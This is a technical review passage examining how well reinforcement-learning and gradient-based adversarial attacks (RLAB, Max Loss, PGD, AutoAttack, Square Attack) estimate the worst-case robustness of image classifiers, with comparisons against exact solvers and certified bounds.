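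Another difficulty is that the papers describe ΔL2 in two ways. In the text, it is the change in distance from the original picture. Because L2 is the square root of a sum of squares, each additional noisy patch then increases the distance by less. At the main noise setting, the first noisy patch adds about 0.245 and the hundredth about 0.012, so the same PD gain earns roughly 20 times the reward late in the attack. A step that lowers the distance and also damages the prediction should be the best kind, but its ΔL2 is negative, which makes its reward negative too unless the code handles such steps separately. In the diagrams, ΔL2 is the distance between the new picture and the previous one. That distance can't be negative, but it penalizes the agent for removing noise just as it does for adding noise.

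It is hard to say how much harm the flawed reward does in practice. The agent in the 2023 papers chooses among only eight values of N, so a flawed reward can't make its choices much worse, and it did need less distortion than the fixed rule. But that comparison doesn't show how much less distortion the same attacker would need with a better reward.

### Results on ImageNet

The main results are for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. RLAB changed the label on all 1,000 ImageNet test pictures within its limit of 3,500 queries. Sarkar and colleagues leave failed attacks out of their averages, which could have skewed the results, but here every attack succeeded. The average L2 distortion is therefore a valid upper bound on the average minimal distortion of those pictures.

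In the 2024 benchmark paper and the 2025 platform paper, no picture needed an L2 perturbation larger than 4.74 to flip its label. ResNet-50's robust accuracy on these pictures is therefore zero at a budget of 4.74. This value is exact, because an attacker can't do better than flip every label.

For the same classifier, patch size and noise level, the reported average fell from 4.01 in the 2023 paper's main results table to 2.48 in the 2024 and 2025 papers. If the samples of pictures were comparable, the 2023 figure was at least 62% above the true average. The success rate was 100% for both averages, so it did not reflect the difference.

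The average also depends heavily on the attacker's settings. The 2025 paper reports these values for ResNet-50, with a success rate of 100% in every row:

| Setting | Average queries | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 patches, noise variance 0.005 (main setting) | 178 | 2.48 |
| 4 × 4 patches | 197 | 11.29 |
| 8 × 8 patches | 188 | 17.52 |
| 16 × 16 patches | 133 | 32.16 |
| 32 × 32 patches | 114 | 63.45 |
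| 2 × 2 patches, noise variance 0.0005 | 981 | 4.42 |
| 2 × 2 patches, noise variance 0.001 | 621 | 5.31 |
| 2 × 2 patches, noise variance 0.01 | 123 | 6.24 |

The classifier's minimal distortion is the same in every row, but the measured value varies by a factor of more than 25. Much of the increase with patch size occurs because, at the same variance, noise on a larger patch has a larger L2. At a variance of 0.005, noise on a single 32 × 32 patch has an L2 of about 3.9, which is more than the 2 × 2 attacker needs for a whole picture.

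The table probably mixes old and new runs. The L2 value for the main setting fell from about 4.0 in the 2023 tables to 2.48, while the values in all the other rows match those tables to the last digit. In the 2023 figures alone, the average L2 rises from 4.03 to 63.45 with patch size and ranges from 4.01 to 6.24 across noise levels. These spreads are smaller than those in the newer table, but the spread for patch size is still very large.

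Picking the setting with the lowest average is legitimate, but taking the lowest value for each picture across all the settings would be better. Even the lowest value tried may be far above the true minimum, and the fall from 4.01 to 2.48 came after the researchers had already tuned the patches and the noise.

### Distortion and queries compared with other attacks

RLAB's tables compare its distortion with that of other black-box attacks. *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) lists Square Attack with an L2 of 5 and labels the column as the average distance. The 2025 paper also lists 5, but describes it as the maximum budget. If 5 is a budget, it isn't evidence that Square Attack needs twice RLAB's 2.48, because an attack with that budget may use more distance than it needs. An experimenter could compare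 the two by running Square Attack on the same pictures with smaller and smaller budgets and recording the smallest one that works for each picture.

The 2025 table gives both an average and a budget for two rival attacks, EigenBA and SimBA. Their averages, 3.6 and 3.98, are slightly better than RLAB's 4.01 from 2023 but worse than its later 2.48. These averages may not be fully comparable, because EigenBA failed on 2% of pictures and SimBA on 1.4%. The 2025 paper's table labels are also unreliable in places. For RLAB's brightness changes, the paper gives 6.94 as the maximum L2 in one table and as the average in another.

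RLAB reports an average of 178 queries on ResNet-50, against 401 for Square Attack, but its number must count something other than runs of the model, most likely steps. Each run returns one set of probabilities for one altered picture, so a single scan that tests 12,544 patches separately takes 12,544 runs, more than three times the limit of 3,500 queries. The training algorithm's limit is 3,500 iterations, and the 2024 paper on images, video and ECG signals states the budget as a maximum number of steps.

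Sarkar and colleagues argue that the scan is efficient because a graphics processor handles the patches in parallel. This saves time, but the model still processes every altered picture, and a company that sells access to its model would presumably charge for each one. The 2023 paper describes a full scan at every step, so 178 steps would take about 2.2 million model runs per picture, not counting the tests of removing noise. The comparison with Square Attack therefore doesn't show that RLAB needs fewer model runs.

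A stronger attacker is always better for measuring worst-case robustness, so extra runs are no objection to using RLAB for that purpose. But they make its lack of gradients less of an excuse. An attacker can estimate the full gradient by changing one number at a time, which takes about 150,000 runs for an ImageNet picture. With 2.2 million runs, it could do this 14 times and follow the gradient, much as DeepFool does.

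RLAB's comparison tables include no white-box attack that searches for the smallest change. This is the most serious gap in the evidence for RLAB's measure, which its developers liken to DeepFool's. Pretrained ResNet-50 weights are public, so anyone testing that classifier can run DeepFool on the same pictures. If DeepFool's changes averaged 0.5, for example, RLAB's 2.48 would be too high by a factor of about five or more. A DeepFool average above 2.48 would favour RLAB, though both values would still be upper bounds.

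### Retraining against one attack and testing with another

Some evidence about attacker strength comes from an experiment with retrained classifiers. Sarkar and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for five more epochs (passes through the training data) on adversarial examples from RLAB, SimBA or Square Attack, and then tested each retrained model against the other two attacks. SimBA is a black-box attack that tries adding or subtracting one preset pattern at a time. On CIFAR-10 the error rates were:

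| Attack used for testing | Retrained on SimBA | Retrained on Square Attack | Retrained on RLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | not reported | 99.80% | 7.81% |
| Square Attack | 55.83% | not reported | 51.61% |
| RLAB | 88.60% | 97.80% | not reported |

The paper reports that the RLAB-trained model has 7.81% error under SimBA, while the SimBA-trained model has 88.60% error under RLAB. It treats the difference as evidence that retraining on RLAB gives a better defence. But both the model and the attacker change between the two results, so the difference could equally mean that RLAB is a stronger attack than SimBA.

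Comparisons are more informative when either the attacker or the model is held fixed. Against the model retrained on SimBA, RLAB caused many more errors than Square Attack (88.60% against 55.83%), which suggests that RLAB was the stronger attacker in that case. Against the model retrained on Square Attack, though, SimBA did slightly better than RLAB. When Square Attack was the attacker, retraining on RLAB instead of SimBA lowered the error rate by only about four points. When SimBA was the attacker, retraining on RLAB looks much better than retraining on Square Attack on CIFAR-10, but on Caltech-101, another image dataset, the error rates were less than a point apart (1.37% and 2.15%).

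The RLAB-trained model also shows how misleading a single attacker can be. Its robust accuracy is about 92% under SimBA but about 48% under Square Attack. If both attacks had the same L2 budget, SimBA's estimate was too high by at least 44 percentage points. The table doesn't show how much further a better attack would lower the accuracy.

Two details limit what the experiment can show about the worst case. The table has no result for RLAB against the model trained on RLAB's own examples, although a separate chart shows that RLAB needed more steps and more distortion after retraining. The paper also defines the error as the failure rate on adversarial examples, which leaves some doubt about whether the attacks generated new images for each retrained model. If the test reused images made to fool the original model, a low error shows only that those images no longer work.

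### Realistic distortions and comparisons between models

RLAB is easier to justify when the question is narrower than finding the smallest distortion among all possible changes. A user can supply a filter, such as blur or a change in brightness, and RLAB searches for damaging ways to apply it. Someone who runs cameras in bad weather may care more about blur than about a carefully computed pixel pattern. A smaller change found by DeepFool would be irrelevant to that user because it lies outside the perturbation set.

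On ResNet-50 the average L2 was 2.48 for Gaussian noise, 3.93 for brightness, 5.33 for blur and 13.58 for dead pixels. The last three are too high as estimates of the classifier's overall minimal distortion. They make sense as measures for separate threat models, though each is still an upper bound within its own perturbation set, and a better choice of patches might lower it.

RLAB uses realistic types of distortion but places them unrealistically. Ordinary camera noise covers the whole picture, and at a variance of 0.005 it would have an L2 of about 27 on an ImageNet image. RLAB needs less than a tenth of that because it puts the noise where the model is most sensitive. Its average L2 therefore describes an adversary limited to natural-looking noise, rather than a camera's own faults, which will rarely be concentrated in those places.

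This aim is an advantage over benchmarks that apply corruptions without regard to the model. One such benchmark, ImageNet-C, is a public set of ImageNet pictures with common corruptions at five levels of severity. In the 2024 benchmark paper, Sarkar and colleagues compared it with pictures distorted by RLAB, using ten models that rank highly for resistance to corruption. For blur at the highest severity, RLAB's pictures lowered accuracy more than ImageNet-C's did, even though their average L2 was 25.6 and ImageNet-C's was 79.8. Retraining on RLAB's examples also seems to help with ordinary corruptions. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, corruption raised ResNet-50's error by 6 percentage points after this retraining, compared with 13 points after training with AugMix, an established method of varying the training pictures.

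RLAB needs label probabilities but no gradients, so it can test a model whose owner keeps the weights secret, if the owner allows enough runs. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Trust-ML* offers the method as a public tool and links to distorted versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models are easier to compare on these datasets because each one gets the same test.

The shared pictures aren't equally hard for every model, however, because RLAB made them to fool a particular classifier. On CIFAR-10 pictures made to fool ResNet-50, that model's accuracy was zero, while VGG-16's was about 9% and Inception-V3's about 12%. A model may score badly just because it resembles the original target. High accuracy on the shared pictures is also weak evidence of worst-case robustness, since RLAB didn't make them to fool the model being tested.

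Running RLAB afresh against each model removes that bias. The experimenter would have to keep the pictures, patch size, noise level, step limit and clean-up the same, because these settings can change the average considerably. Even then, RLAB might fall further short of the minimum on one model than on another. A simple check is to repeat the comparison with different patches or noise and see whether the models stay in the same order. The 2023 papers don't allow even a first comparison on ImageNet, because they report L2 for ResNet-50 but only queries and success rates for Inception-V3 and VGG-16.

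## Controlled comparisons with benchmark attacks on image classifiers

RLAB's published tables mix budgets with averages, so they are a poor basis for comparing it with other attacks. Domico and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They attacked the same networks with their RL attackers and with three established black-box attacks, using images the RL attackers had not trained on. Such a test can show which black-box attacker is strongest, but judging how close that attacker comes to the worst case also requires a white-box attack.

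### The benchmark attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a change δ, often zero, and updates it repeatedly:

δ ← P(δ + αg)

Here α is the step size and g is a direction computed from the gradient. Under an L∞ budget, g contains only the sign of each number in the gradient. Under an L2 budget, g is the gradient rescaled to length 1. If the change δ exceeds the budget, the projection P replaces it with the nearest change within the budget. Otherwise P leaves δ as it is. For example, if the L2 budget is 0.3 and δ has length 0.35, P multiplies every number in δ by 0.3 / 0.35, or about 0.86.

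PGD usually needs few steps against an undefended network. Doldo and colleagues report a median of three steps for an ImageNet ResNet-50 under an L∞ budget of 4/255.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It tries to lower the model's confidence in the true label.
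- Targeted Auto-PGD aims at particular wrong labels and uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio, which compares the model's raw scores. Multiplying all the raw scores by ten changes no label, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The ratio stays the same.
- The targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to a chosen wrong label.
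- Square Attack uses no gradients. It picks a square at a random place, changes the colours inside it, and keeps the change only if the model's scores move towards a wrong label. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so a developer can't weaken it by tuning it badly. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's creators tested it on more than 50 defended models, they measured lower robust accuracy than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

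*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark for robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) says AutoAttack is still its standard tool. In April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget listed 99 models. It gives two figures for each: the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack and the best known value, which may come from another attack. For 95 of the models, the two figures differ by no more than half a percentage point. This is only limited evidence that AutoAttack finds the worst case, since the figures also match when nobody has tried a stronger attack.

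AutoAttack overestimated the robust accuracy of the other four models. One MeanSparse model would rank first with AutoAttack's 75.28%, but a modified gradient attack lowered this to 73.10%, which puts it second. A second MeanSparse model fell from 72.08% to 68.94%. Another model would rank fifth with AutoAttack's 71.28%, but it ranks sixteenth because adversarial examples made on a related model helped lower its robust accuracy to 64.20%. For the k-Winners-Take-All defence, extra restarts of AutoAttack's own components lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. The leaderboard has a column that flags potentially unreliable AutoAttack results. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also cautions against trusting ready-made attack code without validating it.

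### Two RL attackers against Square Attack

Domico and colleagues fine-tuned three networks, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on two datasets of small images, CIFAR-10 and the house-number digits of SVHN. All three networks were undefended, with accuracies between 94.7% and 97.9% on unaltered images. The researchers trained the attackers on half of each dataset's test images and tested them on the other half, which contained 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 13,016 for SVHN.

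The researchers trained the attackers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Changing an action's probability stops improving PPO's training objective once the ratio of the new probability to the old one leaves a set range, initially 0.9 to 1.1 here. If a successful action had probability 0.20, for example, raising it above 0.22 in one update would not improve the objective any further. Over 1,200 updates, they reduced both the width of this range and the learning rate to zero, so the policy would have stopped changing by the end even if better attacks existed.

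The Max Loss attacker earns only the fall in log-confidence, and the environment projects its changes back into an L2 ball of radius 0.3. The Min Norm attacker has no fixed budget but also pays a penalty of c times the growth in L2 distance. (One of the paper's equations puts c on the confidence term instead, but raising c lowered both success and distortion in the experiments, which fits the version given here.)

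If Dₜ is the distance from the original picture after step t, the distance terms in Min Norm's rewards add up to

(0 − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = −D_T

Without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel, and the return is the total fall in log-confidence minus c times the final distortion. This is much closer to the intended goal than RLAB's sum of ratios. With discounting, the cancellation is only partial. The discount factor was 0.99, so distortion added at step 155, the average length of a successful attack on ResNet-50, is penalized only 21% as much as distortion added at the first step.

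The weight on distortion was also tiny. With c = 0.01, the value used for CIFAR-10, a distortion of 0.3 reduces the reward by 0.003, while lowering the confidence from 0.99 to 0.50 increases it by 0.68. The reward therefore gave this agent little incentive to keep its changes small.

These are the success rates on unseen pictures:

| Dataset and network | Max Loss | Square Attack | Difference in points | Min Norm (average L2) |
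|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 59% | 53% | +6 | 62% (0.35) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64% | 61% | +3 | 55% (0.29) |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 28% | 31% | −3 | 17% (0.12) |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 45% | 48% | −3 | 53% (0.36) |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60% | 48% | +12 | 65% (0.42) |
| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 32% | 29% | +3 | 18% (0.18) |

The fair comparison is between Max Loss and Square Attack, because both had an L2 budget of 0.3. Max Loss did better in four of six comparisons, and its average lead across all six was three points. With 5,000 images, the standard error of such a difference is about one point, so the choice of images probably doesn't explain even the smaller gaps. Training a new agent might still change which attack does better.

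The largest gain Domico and colleagues report is 17 points, on SVHN with VGG-16, where Min Norm had a success rate of 65% and Square Attack 48%. But Min Norm's successful changes averaged 0.42 in size, so many were larger than Square Attack was allowed to make. At an equal perturbation budget, the largest gain is 12 points, for Max Loss on the same network.

Max Loss did about as well on unseen images as on the training images. On CIFAR-10, its success rates were 55%, 64% and 30% on the training images and 59%, 64% and 28% on the unseen ones, so it hadn't just memorised individual images.

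Training raised Max Loss's success rate by an average of 9.3% on ResNet-50, 13.2% on VGG-16 and 8.7% on ViT-B/16. If these are percentage points averaged over both datasets, the untrained policy already achieved between 70% and 80% of the final success rate. If they are relative increases, it achieved even more. Most of the success seems to come from keeping only the changes that lowered the model's confidence, which the untrained attacker also did.

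Two other black-box attacks in the comparison did much worse. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 12% to 38% of images and Bandits on 8% to 47%. HopSkipJumpAttack uses only the model's predicted labels, so the RL attackers' advantage over it comes partly from their access to confidence scores.

### White-box results at a similar distance

Domico and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the network mislabels the final image, even if it also mislabeled the original. Measured robust accuracy is therefore one minus the success rate. After Max Loss attacks on CIFAR-10, it was 41% for ResNet-50, 36% for VGG-16 and 72% for ViT-B/16.

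Their comparison had no white-box attack, but other researchers have run such attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 networks. MadryLab's *robustness*, a software library by students in an MIT research group, comes with PGD results for a ResNet-50. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* tests a ten-layer network and a much larger residual network. Its own attack relies on a ReLU network being linear within each of many small regions. The attack finds the smallest change within one region that flips the label, then samples nearby regions for a smaller change. The paper also tests the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients to search for small changes that flip the label.

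| Network | Accuracy without attack | L2 budget | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 of Domico and colleagues | 97.1% | 0.3 | Max Loss (RL) | 41% |
| ResNet-50 of MadryLab | 95.25% | 0.25 | PGD, 100 steps | 7.34% |
| Large residual network | 96% | 0.2 | Linear-region attack | 7% |
| Ten-layer network | 89.2% | 0.3 | Carlini-Wagner | 21.6% |

Any change that fits a budget of 0.25 also fits a budget of 0.3, so the true robust accuracy of the library's ResNet-50 at 0.3 is at most 7.34%. If the ResNet-50 that Max Loss attacked is equally fragile, Max Loss overestimates its robust accuracy by at least 33 points, and more than four in five of the attack's failures are on images where an allowed change does fool the network. If that ResNet-50 is instead as robust as the ten-layer network, the overestimate is at least 19 points, and nearly half of the failures are on such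 images.

This conclusion depends on the pixel scale. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) point out in *ROBIC* that most networks take inputs from 0 to 1, but others take −1 to 1 or −3 to 3, so distances measured on these inputs aren't comparable across networks with different ranges. The white-box results use the 0 to 1 scale. Domico and colleagues don't explicitly state their scale, but they describe the limit on each change as a number between 0 and 1 for images.

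Other pixel scales fit the reported results less well. On a scale of 0 to 255, a distance of 0.3 would be less than one brightness step in a single pixel value, and no attack would be likely to flip 59% of labels with so small a change. On a scale of −1 to 1, it would equal 0.15 on the usual 0 to 1 scale, where white-box attacks leave the large residual network with 18% accuracy, still far below the 41% left by Max Loss. If the distance was measured after dividing the pixel values by their standard deviation, which is about a quarter, the budget would be roughly 0.07 on the usual scale. At 0.075 the best white-box attack leaves the large network with 60% accuracy, so Max Loss, using a few hundred queries per picture, would have outdone gradient attacks. That seems unlikely, and the 0 to 1 scale is the most plausible reading.

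The networks differ too. Domico and colleagues started from networks trained on ImageNet, which may have made theirs somewhat more or less robust than the library's ResNet-50. Neither white-box source covers VGG-16 or a vision transformer, so the 72% for ViT-B/16 could reflect real robustness or a weak attacker. Running PGD on the same three networks would show which, and would take very little work compared with training the RL agents.

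AutoAttack reduces RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 0.0% accuracy, but it does so with an L∞ budget of 8/255. That budget allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74, nearly six times 0.3, so the result doesn't help here.

MadryLab's results also include a white-box figure for ImageNet that the papers on RLAB lack. At an L2 distance of 0.5, PGD reduces an undefended ResNet-50 to 2.98% accuracy, whereas RLAB's changes to images average an L2 distance of 2.48 when it attacks the same architecture.

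### Beating black-box rivals on queries

On CIFAR-10, Max Loss changed ResNet-50's prediction on six more images per hundred than Square Attack did. If that network resembles the library's, the robust accuracy measured with Square Attack was at least 39 percentage points too high and the figure measured with Max Loss at least 33 points too high, so Max Loss reduced the error by less than a sixth.

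The number of queries is even less informative about the worst case. Domico and colleagues average it over successful attacks only, so an attacker that fools the model on just the easiest pictures looks efficient. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/16, Min Norm needed fewer queries on average than Square Attack (148 versus 344), but it also succeeded on fewer pictures (17% versus 31%).

Suppose attacker A makes a classifier mislabel 50 easy images, using 100 queries on each, and then stops. Attacker B succeeds on the same 50 images with 100 queries each, and on 30 harder ones with 600 each. B averages about 288 queries per success, nearly three times A's average, but it is the better choice for measuring worst-case robustness because it finds every failure A finds and 30 more.

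The averages also leave out the queries used in training. Domico and colleagues used a standard software library that defaults to 2,048 steps per PPO update. If they kept that default, 1,200 updates took about 2.5 million queries. Spread over 5,000 test pictures, that adds about 490 queries per picture, more than Square Attack's average of 335 for ResNet-50. The addition would be negligible for an attacker who went on to attack millions of pictures.

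An attack can outperform other black-box attacks and still greatly overestimate a model's worst-case robustness. Maho and colleagues measured the distortion needed to halve the accuracy of each of 16 ImageNet models, using a fast white-box attack and a black-box attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. The black-box attack needed about 20 times as much distortion on average, even though it had beaten three other label-only attacks in a preliminary test and more queries no longer improved its results. RL attackers that use confidence scores have more information, so the factor of 20 doesn't directly apply to them.

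The black-box results didn't rank the models reliably either. Halving the accuracy of AlexNet, an old network, took a distortion of 0.19 with the white-box attack and 2.17 with the black-box attack. For the newer SEResNeXt50, the values were 0.12 and 5.01. The black-box attack makes SEResNeXt50 look more than twice as robust as AlexNet, although SEResNeXt50 is less robust to the white-box attack. Maho and colleagues found a negative correlation between the two measures across the models.

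### When gradients mislead

Gradient attacks aren't always the better measure of robustness, because gradient masking, also known as obfuscated gradients, can make them fail. For example, a classifier might round every number in a picture to the nearest tenth before using it. Moving a number from 0.52 to 0.53 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Moving it to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, which could change the label. An attacker that tries changes of 0.05 can reach the new rounded value without using a gradient.

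A defence can also add randomness, such as noise or a random resize, so that the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. White-box attackers can respond by averaging the gradient over many random runs. They can also get around the rounding by replacing it with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. The corrected RobustBench figures for the two MeanSparse models come from an attack that used this kind of replacement.

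These answers only work if the attacker notices the problem, and *Auto-ART* describes two cases where it is easy to miss. TRADES, a well-established training method that isn't meant to hide gradients, can mask them at some settings. Evaluators have also overestimated the robustness of defences that clean pictures with a diffusion model, because they computed the gradients wrongly and tested each picture with a single random run.

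An attack can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* reports attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits that its developers had trained against L∞ attacks. At an L2 distance of 2.0, the classifier's accuracy was 53.6% under PGD with 10,000 random restarts, but only 3.2% under the linear-region attack.

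An attacker that never uses gradients avoids this failure. Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and Joosen argue in *AutoAttacker* that their RL attacker, which is unrelated to AutoAttack, is robust to gradient obfuscation because it assumes nothing about whether the target is differentiable. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to Square Attack, a random search that involves no learning. Extra restarts of Square Attack helped to cut the figure for k-Winners-Take-All to 7.40%. To show that RL adds something, an experimenter would have to compare it with random search on defences where gradient attacks fail. Domico and colleagues tested only undefended networks, where gradient attacks work best.

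Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024), in *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, did test an RL attacker against a defence based on noise. They trained PPO agents to fool three networks that recognise 43 kinds of traffic sign. An agent changed one pixel at a time, up to 32 of the 1,024 in a picture. It lost 1 point per change, gained 10 for a wrong label and lost 10 if it ran out of changes. The agents got one of four kinds of feedback from the network:

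- the predicted label alone
- the label and its confidence
- the label and the confidences of all classes
- the label, its true confidence, and random values for the other classes

The random values used as a defence slowed the agents down at first, but by the end of training the success rates for each model were within one or two points of each other under all four kinds of feedback. The rates were about 74% for ResNet18, 73% for MobileNetV2 and 83% for DenseNet121. They cover all attempts since training began, including early failures, so they probably understate how strong the agents became.

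The study's main claim is that noise can help the attacker. For one sign on MobileNetV2, the success rate of agents facing the noise was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of agents that saw only labels, and about 16 points higher than that of the other agents. But noise gave the best result for only 7 of the 129 combinations of sign and network. The researchers describe one training run of about 24 hours for each network and kind of feedback. With so many comparisons and no repeated runs, chance could explain some of those seven results.

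The experiment is a weak test of whether RL overcomes obfuscated gradients. The noise left the predicted label and its confidence accurate and altered only the confidences reported for other classes. An attacker with the network's weights could ignore the noise and compute ordinary gradients. Agents that saw only labels eventually did about as well as the others, so the agents hardly needed the information the defence concealed. Bakos and colleagues ran no other attack on the same networks, so it is unknown how many of the remaining pictures a stronger attacker would have flipped with 32 pixels.

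### Combining attacks picture by picture

An experimenter can use both an RL attacker and a gradient attack. Any successful attack proves that the image is vulnerable, so the best estimate counts an image as robust only if every attack on it failed.

Suppose a network labels 100 pictures correctly. One attack makes it mislabel 60 of them and another 55, with 43 in common. Together the attacks succeed on 60 + 55 − 43 = 72 pictures, so measured robust accuracy is 28%, compared with 40% and 45% for the attacks separately. Averaging the two accuracies would give 42.5%, which is further from the worst case than the 40% from the stronger attack alone.

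AutoAttack already combines its four attacks in this way, but all the attacks must stay within the same perturbation set. For instance, Min Norm's successes at a distance above 0.3 can't count when measuring robust accuracy at 0.3.

The totals alone don't determine the combined result. In the example, the overlap could be anywhere from 15 to 55 pictures, so the two attacks together could flip anywhere from 60 to all 100. Similarly, in Domico and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, Max Loss flipped 59% and Square Attack 53%, so the combined robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 41%. A list of the pictures each attack flipped would give the exact figure. It would also show how many pictures only the RL attacker flipped, which is what it would add to an existing set of attacks. An RL attacker with a mediocre success rate could still be worth including if it finds failures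 that the others miss.

Using the overlap between the two attacks to estimate how many vulnerable pictures both missed gives too low a number, because pictures that are easy for one attack tend to be easy for another. The second attack flipped 43 of the 60 pictures that the first attack flipped, or 72%. If the attacks succeeded independently on vulnerable pictures, the second would flip about 72% of all vulnerable pictures, so its 55 successes would imply a total of about 77, only five more than the attacks found. But if both attacks make only sparse changes, every remaining picture could be vulnerable to the same dense change, and both attacks would miss it.

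Adding more attacks doesn't guarantee a close estimate either. Earlier researchers ran 11 attacks on the digit classifier described above and kept the best result for each picture. At a distance of 1.5, they could not bring its robust accuracy below 35%, but the linear-region attack alone brought it to 25.8%.

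## Checks against exact solutions and certified bounds

On a small enough network, an exact solver can find the true worst case in a reasonable time. An experimenter can then run an attack on the same network and measure how much the attack overestimates robustness. On larger networks, a certified bound can only give a maximum for that overestimate.

### How close attacks come to the minimal distortion

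In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used the *Reluplex* solver on a classifier of handwritten digits with only 72 hidden units. The solver determines whether any image within a given distance of the original gets a chosen wrong label. Suppose an attack has succeeded at a distance of 0.06. If the solver finds such an image within 0.03, the minimum distance for a successful attack is at most 0.03. If it proves there is none, the minimum is between 0.03 and 0.06. The researchers kept halving the range until it was narrower than 0.001, which takes six rounds from 0.06.

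They took the starting points from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Using ten pictures with nine wrong labels each, they ran 90 searches on an ordinary network and 90 on a network with adversarial training (training on attacked pictures). Under the L∞ distance, 38 searches finished on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. In both groups, the exact distortion averaged about 12% less than the attack's.

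Some errors were much larger than the average. In many cases the exact distortion was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's, and at 40% the attack's distortion is 1.67 times the true value. The attack had followed the gradient to a point where no small change helped, although a closer adversarial image lay in another direction. Starting with a random step hardly improved the results, so restarting the attack would probably not have exposed the error. The errors also clustered, and for the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact distortions were 21% to 47% smaller, depending on the wrong label.

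The comparison also over-represents cases where the attack found a nearby picture. On the ordinary network, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 in the searches that finished and about 0.078 in the 52 that ran out of time. Nobody knows how far the attack was from the minimum in those 52.

The attack compared the two networks accurately. In the 35 searches that finished on both, adversarial training raised the attack's average distance by a factor of 4.3 and the exact average by a factor of 4.2, because the attack overestimated the distance by a similar factor on each network. In seven of the 35, though, the exact distance was smaller on the adversarially trained network.

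### Exact robust accuracy

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found a much faster way to get exact answers. They write the whole network as a set of linear constraints plus some on/off switches. For a ReLU unit, y = max(0, x), whose input x can range from a negative l to a positive u, the constraints are

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

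where the switch a is 0 or 1. With a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x. The solver works through the settings of the switches and discards whole groups of them once it has shown that they contain no damaging picture. A unit whose input never changes sign within the perturbation set needs no switch. In one network with 4,804 units, only about 121 needed a switch for a typical picture.

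For five classifiers of handwritten digits, the solver determined whether any attack within the budget could succeed on each test picture, so Tjeng and colleagues could compare PGD with the exact robust accuracy. Four of the classifiers are convolutional networks with the same design, trained separately using certified training, which lowers a proved upper limit on the model's loss. The fifth is a fully connected network with adversarial training. The budgets are L∞ distances, and the table includes the best certified bound from earlier methods for each network.

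| Network | Budget | Earlier certified bound | Exact robust accuracy | Under PGD | PGD's overestimate in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% | 0.27 |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 84.59% | 90.26% | 90.97% | 0.71 |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% | 1.14 |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% | 3.09 |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% | 9.76 |

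PGD came very close to the exact result at the small budgets but fell well short of it at the largest. The network in the last row labels 73.87% of unaltered pictures correctly, and for 22.85% of all pictures, an allowed change can turn a correct label into a wrong one. PGD failed to find such a change for 43% of those pictures. It was most likely to fail when a picture's minimal distortion was only just within the budget, presumably because few of the allowed changes to such a picture cause an error.

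Neither study tested an RL attacker. Such an attacker would probably do worse than PGD on these networks because it doesn't use their gradients, but this guess hasn't been tested.

### Why small networks may mislead

A digit picture has 784 numbers, while an ImageNet photograph has 150,528. An attacker that changes five numbers per step, like that of Domico and colleagues, could alter a whole digit picture in 157 steps but would need more than 30,000 for a photograph. Its limited actions could therefore leave a negligible gap from the true worst case on digits but a large one on photographs. Matching the exact answers on digits would be much easier for an RL attacker than finding the worst case on photographs, which is the test that matters.

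The networks that a solver can handle are also unusual. Certified training tends to produce units that never change sign within the perturbation set. If no unit changed sign, the network would be linear there, and a gradient attack would be unlikely to miss the worst case. When Tjeng and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network of the same convolutional design, the average time per picture rose from 3.5 to 136 seconds, and the solver could still only bound robust accuracy between 92.79% and 95.79%.

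The largest network tested had 107,496 units and classified CIFAR-10 pictures. The solver reached a definite answer for all but 0.31% of them, and PGD overestimated the network's robustness by only about one percentage point. But the network labelled just 27% of unaltered pictures correctly, which is too inaccurate for most practical uses.

An attacker's bad results on small networks are more informative than its good ones. If it misses many failures on a network with a few hundred units, there is little reason to trust it on one with millions of weights.

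### Closing in from both sides

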